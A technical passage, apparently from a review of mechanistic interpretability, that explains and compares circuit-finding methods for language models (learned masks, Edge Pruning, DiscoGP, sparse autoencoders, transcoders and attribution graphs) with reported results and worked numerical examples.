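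Masks can still learn a task themselves, though. On part-of-speech tagging, the mask scored 93.4 on BERT, 87.5 with the main layers reset and 71.5 with everything reset. The output layer may account for some of this, since it could learn to link common words with their usual tags. But choosing which parts of a network to remove is also a form of training. Cao and colleagues cite work by Mallya and colleagues in which masks alone adapted an image classifier to new tasks. A mask can therefore produce a circuit that performs the task in a way the unpruned model does not.

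### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, puts gates on edges instead of nodes. In a normal transformer, every component reads the same residual stream. In Edge Pruning, each component reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program keeps those outputs in a list instead of adding them up. When a gate is closed, the component receives the earlier output from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. Storing the outputs separately takes more memory, but it lets the search cut one connection of an attention head while keeping the others.

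The gates use the hard concrete distribution. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of edges to remove, rather than a fixed λ, and raised that target gradually from zero. The penalty adjusts during training to keep the search close to the target. The search had trouble removing enough edges when only edges had gates, so the team also gave each node a gate that cuts all its outgoing edges at once.

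They compared the method with ACDC and edge attribution patching on GPT-2 small. The IOI prompts came from 30 templates, and they tested the circuits on 36,084 prompts that the search had not used. Earlier studies had usually tested circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. These were the results with 96.6% of edges removed, where a lower KL divergence means predictions closer to the full model's.

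| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's time barely changes because it runs for the same number of steps in both cases. In another comparison on IOI, it matched ACDC's faithfulness with about 2.65 times fewer edges. The advantage was small on easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging edges one at a time works well enough on those tasks. Their figures don't prove that redundancy causes the gap on harder tasks, but a method that judges edges together should do better when the edges interact.

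Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Edge Pruning finds the right circuit, and not just a faithful one, using Tracr. This tool compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Edge Pruning recovered every edge of the circuit and no others in two such models, one that reverses a list and one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Mondorf and colleagues did the same at the level of neurons for four compiled programs, using continuous sparsification. These checks on the search are useful but easy, because a compiled model contains what its program needs, while a trained model has overlapping features and spare copies. Even so, Bhaskar and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to get the list-reversing circuit.

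They then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code that is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They pruned the model once with a plain instruction as the prompt and once with three solved examples. Both times, pruning removed more than 99.9% of the roughly 3.87 million edges between the model's heads and MLP layers.

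| Prompt | Edges kept | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82% | 90% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits' accuracies are close to the model's, but the circuits give a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten. So the circuits must get some prompts right that the model gets wrong. The two circuits share 653 edges, and these alone reach 72.5% accuracy with the instruction and 68.25% with the examples. This suggests the model uses some of the same components for both kinds of prompt.

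Each pruning run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors. The resulting circuit was harder to understand than to find, because each edge carries the entire output of a head or an MLP layer, and a thousand such edges are too many to read. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region, where a pair of heads seems to combine an operator with the values on either side of it, and left the rest unexplained.

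### Requiring the rest of the model to fail

In the example with two copies, the ordinary objective finds one copy and gives no sign of the other. DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, adds a term to the loss for this purpose. It trains gates on individual weights and on edges, sets whatever it removes to zero, and minimises

$$L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$$

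The first term of the loss is lower when the circuit gives the full model's answer, and the last term penalizes the circuit's size. For the middle term, the program reverses the mask, runs everything outside the circuit, and adds a penalty if the output differs from an even guess among the possible answers. If the circuit contains only copy A, the remainder contains copy B and still performs the task, which raises the loss. With this term, keeping both copies gives a lower total loss than keeping one, provided λ_c is large enough compared with λ_s.

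On IOI in GPT-2 small, DiscoGP kept 1.8% of the weights and 2.0% of the edges. The circuit chose the right name on every test prompt, while the rest of the model did so 49.2% of the time, which is close to chance. It isn't clear how much the completeness term contributed to the remainder's low score. Yu and colleagues also ran Cao and colleagues' subnetwork probing, which has no such term. It kept a similar share of the weights, and its remainder scored 50.0%. The two methods differed more in the edges they kept, since subnetwork probing masks only weights and left every edge in place.

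The term had a larger effect on a grammar task, choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". DiscoGP's remainder scored 26%, compared with 39% for subnetwork probing. But if there are only two options, 26% is well below chance, so the remainder still carries information about the right word. And if the mask takes an early component that most of the network depends on, the remainder will fail whether or not it contains a second mechanism.

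Yu and colleagues found that ACDC's IOI circuit, with 2.5% of the edges, chose the right name only 51.6% of the time. They tested it with zero ablation, whereas ACDC had selected its edges by replacing activations with those from other prompts. They defend the stricter test by noting that such replacements leave most of the signal in place. On IOI, the original and replacement activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. However, changing a name might alter only a small part of a vector while removing everything that matters for the task. The poor score may reflect the change of ablation as much as the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided that mismatch by using replacement activations throughout, and ACDC still did badly on IOI when it had to remove most edges.

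### Why the search stops at a local optimum

A learned mask gives a small circuit, but not one that is provably the smallest, because there are too many sets of nodes for any search to try them all. Gradient descent changes the gates step by step and stops where no small change helps. That point is a local optimum, so a better circuit may exist elsewhere.

The search can get stuck when two contributions nearly cancel, like those Turner and colleagues found in their tiny transformer. Removing both would make the circuit smaller and barely change the model's output, but as long as both are present, the slope for each gate points towards keeping it. Random gates sometimes close both at once, which may help, but more often they close only one. ACDC has the same problem because it tests one edge at a time.

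Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much the outcome depends on chance by running Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits were almost equally small and equally faithful, but their edges differed. For most pairs of circuits, the shared edges made up between 50% and 70% of the two circuits' combined set of edges. At that overlap, two circuits of 1,000 edges each would share roughly 670 to 820. Some edges therefore seem essential and others interchangeable.

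Bhaskar and colleagues also removed single edges from a circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. When removing an edge affected the model, it nearly always affected the circuit too. But removing some edges had a slight effect on the circuit and none on the model, as would happen if the model had a backup that the mask had pruned away. They advise researchers to check anything they learn from a circuit on the full model.

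## Sparse autoencoder latents as the parts of a circuit

Researchers who use a mask or a ranking to find a circuit can only select from the nodes they have defined. Neurons and attention heads are hard to interpret in a dense model, so sparse autoencoder latents can be used as the nodes instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train each autoencoder for one location in the model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They run ordinary text through the frozen model, collect the activation vectors x at that location, and train the autoencoder to reproduce them. Its encoder computes one number for each latent, and its decoder turns those numbers back into a vector:

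$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i v_i + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent i, and $v_i$ is the direction, of length 1, that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the encoder weights, the directions and the offsets b to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes activity in the latents. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M have 64 latents for every entry of x. Without the second term, that many latents could reproduce x perfectly using meaningless directions.

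In the triangle network, which has three features in two neurons, an autoencoder can give each feature its own latent. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three feature directions, uses them in both encoder and decoder, and has no offsets. When only feature 1 is active, the neurons output (1, 0). The encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, the ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (1, 0). When features 1 and 2 are both active, the neurons output (0.5, 0.87) and the latents output 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reconstruction is then (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the real activation, and the other half is the error term.

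The sum of the activations is the L1 penalty. It replaces L0, the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient for training. However, L1 also pushes the activation of every active latent slightly below its correct value. If a latent should output 1 and the penalty coefficient λ is 0.2, an output of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a loss of 0.19, while the correct output has a loss of 0.20.

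Two other designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty, but k is the same for simple and complicated tokens. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. Training can penalize L0 itself by using a surrogate slope at the threshold, much as Gao and colleagues do for their gates.

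| Encoder's value | ReLU | TopK with k = 1 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Putting the latents into the forward pass

Adding the error term ε to the reconstruction gives back the exact activation:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Marks and colleagues replace x with the right-hand side of this equation while the model runs. The output stays the same, because the two sides are equal. But each latent is now a separate number in the computation, so researchers can ablate it or measure how the output changes with it.

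The program has to hold ε fixed when it computes the slope for a latent. If it recalculated ε as x minus the reconstruction, ε would cancel any change the latent made to the reconstruction, and every latent would seem to have no effect.

The circuit's nodes are the latents and the error terms. On prompts that follow a template, the same latent at two token positions counts as two nodes. On ordinary text, where positions have no fixed role, Marks and colleagues add up a latent's effects over all positions and treat the latent as one node.

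### Transcoders

Autoencoder latents describe activations at one location, but they don't show how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable latent typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A researcher who traces a latent through an MLP must either include all those neurons, which makes the circuit unmanageably large, or rely on gradients that hold only near the prompt being studied.

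A transcoder replaces the MLP layer. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder and a decoder, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input. Suppose latent A in layer 2 writes along a direction d in the residual stream, and latent B in layer 5 reads along a direction e. A's direct contribution to B's input is A's activation multiplied by the dot product of d and e. If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 0.8. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt, apart from a rescaling of the stream before each layer. The strength of paths through attention heads still varies, because the attention weights depend on the prompt.

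In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, a single latent can represent it, whereas ordinary transcoders need a separate latent for each of those layers.

Both kinds of transcoder make connections easier to trace, but they do so by replacing the MLP layers, and a transcoder may compute the right output differently from the layers it replaces. Autoencoder latents instead redescribe activations that the real model computed. Researchers use transcoders mainly for attribution graphs, which map the influences behind a single prediction.

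### How Marks and colleagues find a circuit

Marks and colleagues put autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Their main task is subject-verb agreement. Each example pairs a clean prompt, such as "The teacher", with a patch prompt that changes the subject's number, here "The teachers". The performance measure m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

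They first run the model on both prompts and store the activation of every latent and error term. The quantity they want for each node a is its indirect effect, the change in m when the node takes its value from the patch prompt and the rest of the input stays the same:

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

With so many latents, measuring this directly is too slow. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching, which uses only the slope at the clean activation, gave accurate estimates except in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where they were too small. They therefore use integrated gradients, which average the slope over N = 10 points between the patch activation and the clean one:

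$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}, \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.1,\ \dots,\ 0.9\}$$

Suppose m equals a node's activation up to a cap of 1, and the node's value is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the patch prompt. The true indirect effect is −1. Attribution patching estimates no effect because the slope is zero at the clean value. Integrated gradients averages the slopes at ten points: 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The slope is 1 at the three points below the cap and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.3 and the estimate is −4 × 0.3 = −1.2. This slightly overstates the size of the effect but no longer misses it.

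They average each node's estimate over all the examples and keep the nodes whose average, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold. Then they score the edges between those nodes:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u \to d} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

If the upstream node u falls by 2, the downstream node d rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in u, and m rises by 0.3 for each unit increase in d, then the edge's effect is −2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.3. For an edge between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, the method subtracts the part of the effect that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, since other edges already account for it. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

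### The subject-verb agreement circuits

The four versions of the task range from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun and verb come between the subject and the verb to be predicted. In Pythia-70M, circuits of latents needed about 100 nodes, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500. The difference was larger in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Circuits of latents with about 500 nodes recovered most of its performance on new prompts, while circuits of neurons needed about 50,000 nodes to recover half.

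These counts cover only the last two thirds of each circuit. Marks and colleagues excluded the first third from their evaluation because nodes in early layers mostly handle particular words, and the test prompts contained different words from those used to find the circuits.

The latents were also necessary for the task. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with every error term left in place. Ablating neurons to get the same result took hundreds of them in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

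Raising the threshold made the circuits small enough to read but lowered their faithfulness to 0.21, so they account for only about a fifth of the performance. For sentences with a relative clause, the circuit has 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. In both circuits, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb forms. Other latents detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry the subject's grammatical number to the end of the clause. Gemma-2-2B also has latents that stay active until a noun phrase ends and track its number.

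### The error terms

Although the autoencoders for Pythia-70M miss only roughly 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, removing the residual-stream error terms from the circuits severely damaged performance and limited how much of it even a large circuit could recover. Removing the attention and MLP error terms did less harm. Consistent with this, replacing the residual stream after one layer with its reconstruction raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.24 to 0.58, while replacing an attention output raised it by 0.01 to 0.05.

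*What is the functional role of SAE errors* investigates what the residual-stream errors contain, using Gemma-2-2B and the relative-clause task. Ablating the errors destroyed the circuit's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. One explanation is that the errors carry partially computed features, spread over several layers, that the later latents need. A commenter suggested instead that the next layers malfunction because an activation without its error term is unlike anything they normally receive. However, replacing only the errors with those from the other prompt pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors seem to contain some information about the prompt. Both explanations may be partly right. The experiments also showed that a circuit's average faithfulness can hide large differences between prompts.

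Error terms also distort comparisons of circuit size. Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* that a worse autoencoder can produce a smaller circuit. Whatever the latents miss goes into the error term, which counts as one node no matter how much it contains. In the extreme case, the latents never activate and the error terms hold everything that varies. Pythia-70M has six layers with three autoencoders each, plus one for the token embeddings, so 19 error terms per token position would reproduce the model perfectly without explaining how it works. Ranking circuits by faithfulness per node can therefore favor worse autoencoders.

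Removing a few latents stopped the model from doing the task even though the error terms stayed in place, so the agreement circuits are not an extreme case of this kind. Marks and colleagues also noticed that the error terms accounted for a smaller share of the total effect with better autoencoders. Reporting that share next to the number of nodes would make the problem visible. Leaving the error terms out of the circuit removes the incentive, but the latents must then recover the performance alone.

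### Which neurons lost the comparison?

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinear function produced it. Their neuron circuits consist of entries of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. These differ from the neurons inside an MLP layer, all of which contribute to each entry of the MLP's output.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the agreement experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using code adapted from Marks and colleagues. It found circuits on 300 pairs of prompts, tested them on 40 others, and allowed error terms in the latent circuits. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons inside the MLP layers were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, but still somewhat larger than the latent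 circuits.

They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to line features up with individual neurons. Nothing comparable happens to the entries of the MLP's output. Like an autoencoder, the neurons also decompose that output into a sum of fixed directions with varying strengths, but without an error term.

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by scoring the nodes with RelP, a method from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025). Slopes can be very unreliable in deep networks, so RelP treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants when working backwards from the output. For example, it holds the attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates from RelP and attribution patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large with the effects of actually replacing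 activations. The correlations were 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the performance. RelP improved the latent circuits only slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the residual stream. Neurons also did well when the search used only the original prompts, without the versions that changed the subject's number.

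This result is strong evidence that the earlier comparison made neurons look worse than they are. But the 200 neurons can't be compared directly with the 100 nodes in Pythia-70M. The models differ, and each circuit in the newer study uses only one kind of node, so the study ablated the MLP neurons outside the circuit but left the attention heads running. Marks and colleagues' circuits also had to account for the attention outputs.

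The neuron circuits are also hard to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. In a separate case study, they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

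### Latents that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, a transcoder might be relearning many of them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. In these models a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and they treated the two cases as separate units.

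Such latents are rare in early layers but common in later ones. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they make up 6% to 37% of all latents, depending on model size, and 58% to 83% of the latent activity. They are usually active on only about a third of the tokens that activate their neuron. In these cases, the transcoder has mostly added a threshold to a neuron the model already had.

The latents that match neurons are also the ones that depend most on the model rather than on the transcoder's random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those weights. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close counterpart in the other transcoder, and about 7,600 of these matched a neuron. With a million latents, only about 22,000 had a counterpart, and roughly half of those matched a neuron. So most of the extra latents in the larger transcoders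 depended on the starting weights.

They also compared how small changes in an MLP layer's input affect the output of the real layer and of the transcoder. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The latents that match neurons scored the same alone, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron-matching latents in one layer cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

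The study applies mainly to transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that autoencoders trained on MLP outputs may copy fewer neurons, and neurons inside an MLP can't replace latents in the residual stream. Their test of small changes doesn't show what happens under large interventions such as ablation. In their direct comparison, the most active neurons predicted the model's output better than transcoders only after the researchers trained an extra linear map to correct the neurons' combined output. Even then, the transcoders reproduced the MLP's activations more accurately.

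### What latents still offer

Latents no longer appear to give much smaller circuits than neurons, at least for agreement. A better argument for using them is that they are easier to understand, but some of the evidence for this has the same weakness as the original size comparison. Human raters gave the latents in one of Marks and colleagues' agreement circuits an average interpretability score of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the neurons. But the neurons again included entries of the residual stream and attention outputs, which have no particular reason to be interpretable.

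Marks and colleagues also used readable latents to correct a biased classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession only 61.9% of the time, because it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers read the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and ablated them, which raised accuracy to 88.5%. When they instead ablated the 55 neurons most responsible for the reliance on gender, chosen with the help of the balanced data, accuracy reached only 75.5%. This shows that a person can find and remove an unwanted influence by reading latents, though it doesn't rule out doing the same with neurons inside the MLP layers.

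Shabalin and Piotrowski provide more direct evidence that latents can separate rare features that neurons mix together. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they examined the text that most strongly activated the best latent and the best neuron. The latent responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. In another example, Gemma 3 4B represented the colour red with three neurons that also respond to other things, while the transcoder had latents for red that combined two to four neurons. In an automated interpretability test, neurons did about as well as latents when the test used only their strongest activations, but worse when it included weaker ones.

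Small neuron circuits are therefore compatible with superposition. The agreement prompts follow a few templates and differ mainly in one property, so a few hundred neurons may be enough to tell singular from plural, even if many of those neurons respond to other features in other text. For a task like this, neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training and leaving no error term. They are a weaker choice when the task depends on something as specific as a two-word phrase, which may have its own latent but not its own neuron.

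## Pruning among sparse autoencoder latents

Marks and colleagues scored each latent separately, which can give misleading scores when latents are redundant or only work together. Caples and colleagues instead evaluated latents jointly by training a mask over them.

They also wanted to study a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Marks and colleagues used three autoencoders per layer, which would mean 240 for an 80-layer model. Caples and colleagues used only four, all on the residual stream and about ten layers apart. Later layers get all their information from the residual stream, so the latents kept at each of these points must carry everything the rest of the model needs for the task. Using so few autoencoders limited the damage from reconstruction errors, so the researchers could leave out the error terms.

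The prompts follow templates, and the mask has a separate gate for each latent at each token position. A closed gate mean-ablates its latent, replacing the activation with the latent's average at that position, so latents that are equally active on every prompt, such as one for Python code, don't need to be in the circuit. The mask is trained by continuous sparsification to make the circuit's logit difference match the model's. A commenter later found a mistake in the code that computes the averages, but wasn't sure how much it affected the results.

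### Masks compared with integrated gradients

Caples and colleagues used four tasks. In two of them, the model predicts the output of short Python programs that look up a name in a dictionary or a position in a list. When the name or position doesn't exist, the right continuation is "Traceback", the first word of Python's error message. The other two tasks were IOI and subject-verb agreement across a relative clause.

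On every task, the mask recovered more of the performance with fewer latents than integrated gradients did. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. The two methods were closest on the agreement task. On dictionary lookups, which needed larger circuits, integrated gradients never recovered half of the performance.

Caples and colleagues suspect that a threshold leaves some latents orphaned, meaning that they matter in the full model but act through later latents that scored too low to be kept. They demonstrated the problem in a toy example. For real circuits, they proposed scoring the latents again inside the pruned circuit to see whether some have lost their effect.

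A mask can also select latents that solve the task but that the model doesn't use. To check for this, they took an agreement circuit with 55 latents and ablated five random sets of 14 in both the circuit and the full model. The circuit and the full model had similar logit differences in most cases. Ablating all 55 latents in the full model reduced its logit difference to zero, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. But random sets are an easier test of completeness than greedy search, and the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues did well on random sets but failed the greedy search.

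They also trained ten masks with different sparsity penalties. The latents in the smaller circuits were nearly always in the larger ones too, so a higher penalty removed latents without replacing them. This is weaker evidence of stability than repeating the search from different random starting points, as Bhaskar and colleagues did with Edge Pruning.

### Using a circuit to predict a failure

The circuit for dictionary lookups relied on latents that detect when a token repeats an earlier one. If the requested name has appeared before, the model gives a value. Otherwise, it predicts an error. This rule works as long as names appear only as keys, which Python uses for lookups. Caples and colleagues realised that it should fail if the requested name appears as a value.

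Their first prompt matched five names to ages, including `"Ethan": 18`, and asked for `age["Ethan"]`. The model gave "1", the first digit of 18, a probability of 95%. They then swapped the names and numbers, so the entry became `18: "Ethan"`. Asking for `age["Ethan"]` then causes an error, because "Ethan" is no longer a key. The full model still gave "1" a probability of 66%, and "Traceback" came fourth with 7.8%.

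This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake by the unpruned model. But it is a single example with other possible explanations. Every number in both dictionaries starts with 1, so the model may have expected some number without looking up Ethan's. Swapping names and numbers could also confuse the model for reasons unrelated to repetition. Asking a swapped dictionary for a name that isn't in it would help rule that out.

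### Why IOI needs many latents

The latents at four points in the model show what information the model needs, but not where or how it computes that information. A commenter gave the extreme case of a single autoencoder on the last layer, which reproduces the model's output but explains almost nothing about how the model produced it. The mask also doesn't measure connections between latents, and the arrows in the circuit diagrams show only the direction in which attention can move information.

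These limits are clearest on IOI. For the model to output a name, a latent must represent that name at every autoencoder it passes through, even if the layers in between do nothing with it. If each of 100 names needs its own latent at each of the four autoencoders, the circuit has at least 400 latents. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found can handle any of these names, because a name mover copies whichever name it attends to. A mechanism that uses few heads can therefore require many latents.

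Caples and colleagues suggest training autoencoders on the change in the residual stream between two points, instead of on its full contents. The autoencoder would then need no latent for a name that the stream carries unchanged from one point to the other.

### Attribution graphs for a single prompt

Transcoders make it possible to trace the connections as well. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use cross-layer transcoders to build an attribution graph for one prediction on one prompt.

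They first replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. This alone isn't accurate enough, since an 18-layer test model using their largest transcoder produced the same top token as the original on only half of the test prompts. They therefore add error terms for whatever the transcoder misses on the prompt, and freeze the attention weights and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values on that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly.

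The graph's nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Freezing the attention weights and the rescaling makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear. The edge from latent s to latent t is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the paths between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

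Around a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, a program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. It then calculates each node's influence by multiplying the rescaled edges along each path from the node to the output and adding up the products. It keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, and then keeps the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

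Suppose an output logit receives 3 from latent A and −1 from latent B. A gets half of its input from C and half from D, while B gets all of its input from D. Ignoring tokens and error terms, and assuming that A and B respond in proportion to their inputs, the scores are:

| Latent | Influence | Share of total | Change in logit if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 37.5% | −3 |
| D | 0.625 | 31.25% | −0.5 |
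| C | 0.375 | 18.75% | −1.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 12.5% | +1 |

With a limit of 80%, the program keeps A and D, although removing C would change the logit three times as much as removing D. D raises the logit through A and lowers it through B. These effects partly cancel in the model, but they add up in the score because it uses absolute values. The score is useful for showing everything that feeds into a prediction, but not for finding the smallest sufficient circuit. In a test on 20 prompts, influence still predicted the effect of ablating a latent better than the latent's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

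A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. It also doesn't show why attention heads attend where they do. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by changing the attention weights, which they had frozen. To check the graphs, they changed latents in the original model. Other latents and the output mostly responded as the graphs predicted.

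### Ranking latents on a fixed budget

Researchers often use a language model to describe what each latent responds to. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) estimate that describing a latent and checking the description costs 2.35 cents. In Llama 3.2 1B, a prompt activates 4,188 latents on average, so doing this for all of them would cost about $98. They therefore prune first, and compare five ways of choosing which latents to keep on each prompt. They count a latent once for each token position where they keep it.

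The simplest method keeps the most active latents. Another replaces latents one at a time with their values from a corrupted prompt and measures the effect. RelP and a version of attribution patching for cross-layer transcoders estimate these effects from slopes. The fifth method starts from the attribution patching scores and reconsiders latents near the cutoff. For a borderline latent b and a latent c that is already safely in the circuit, it computes

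$$\text{synergy} = M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

where M is the performance recovered with only those latents restored. If b recovers 0.1, c recovers 0.3 and both together recover 0.6, the synergy is 0.2. The method tests b with eight such partners and moves it up the ranking if the median is positive.

These are the KL divergences between the pruned and full models' predictions on IOI in Llama 3.2 1B:

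| Ranking method | 50 latents | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| One latent at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Synergy helped most with the smallest budget, where 50 latents did as well as 75 chosen by attribution patching alone. With 400 or more latents, the last three methods gave nearly identical results, because a budget that large includes most of the important latents regardless of their exact order.

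Testing one latent at a time worked well at a budget of 50 latents, but larger budgets brought little improvement. When Chen and colleagues replaced a single latent, others usually compensated, and only about 255 latents per prompt had any measurable effect. Beyond that number, the method filled the remaining places at random. Ranking the other latents by slope was still useful, which suggests that they had small effects.

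Circuits small enough for a person to read explain little of the behaviour. On IOI in Llama, the best method reached a faithfulness of 0.30 with 50 latents, 0.58 with 400 and 0.76 with 800. Pruning to a small number of latents can also remove informative parts of the mechanism. In one prompt, the 100-latent circuit included a latent that responds to the "and" between two names, but the 50-latent circuit did not.

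Each prompt also has its own circuit. Across the 2,000 IOI prompts, the pruned circuits for Llama contained about 4,400 different latents, presumably in part because the prompts used different names. The combined circuit for the task is therefore not small, even though each prompt's circuit is. All five methods rank latents, so the comparison doesn't show whether a learned mask would do better with the same budget.

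### Masks on the connections between latents

A circuit with few latents is still hard to read if each one depends on hundreds of others. With ordinary training, a latent typically depends slightly on many earlier ones. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an attempt to train latents in Pythia-70M that each depend on only a few others.

The method uses cross-layer transcoders for the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs. It puts a gate on each virtual weight, which is the dot product that sets the strength of the direct connection between two latents. It trains the gates together with the latents. Two latents are either connected on all text or never connected, whereas the edges of an attribution graph can differ from one text to another.

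In the sparse network, each latent gets its input from the original embeddings and from the upstream latents it is still connected to. The attention weights come from the original model. A sparse network trained only to give the right outputs could learn a different mechanism, so an additional loss term keeps it close to transcoders and autoencoders that take the model's real activations as input.

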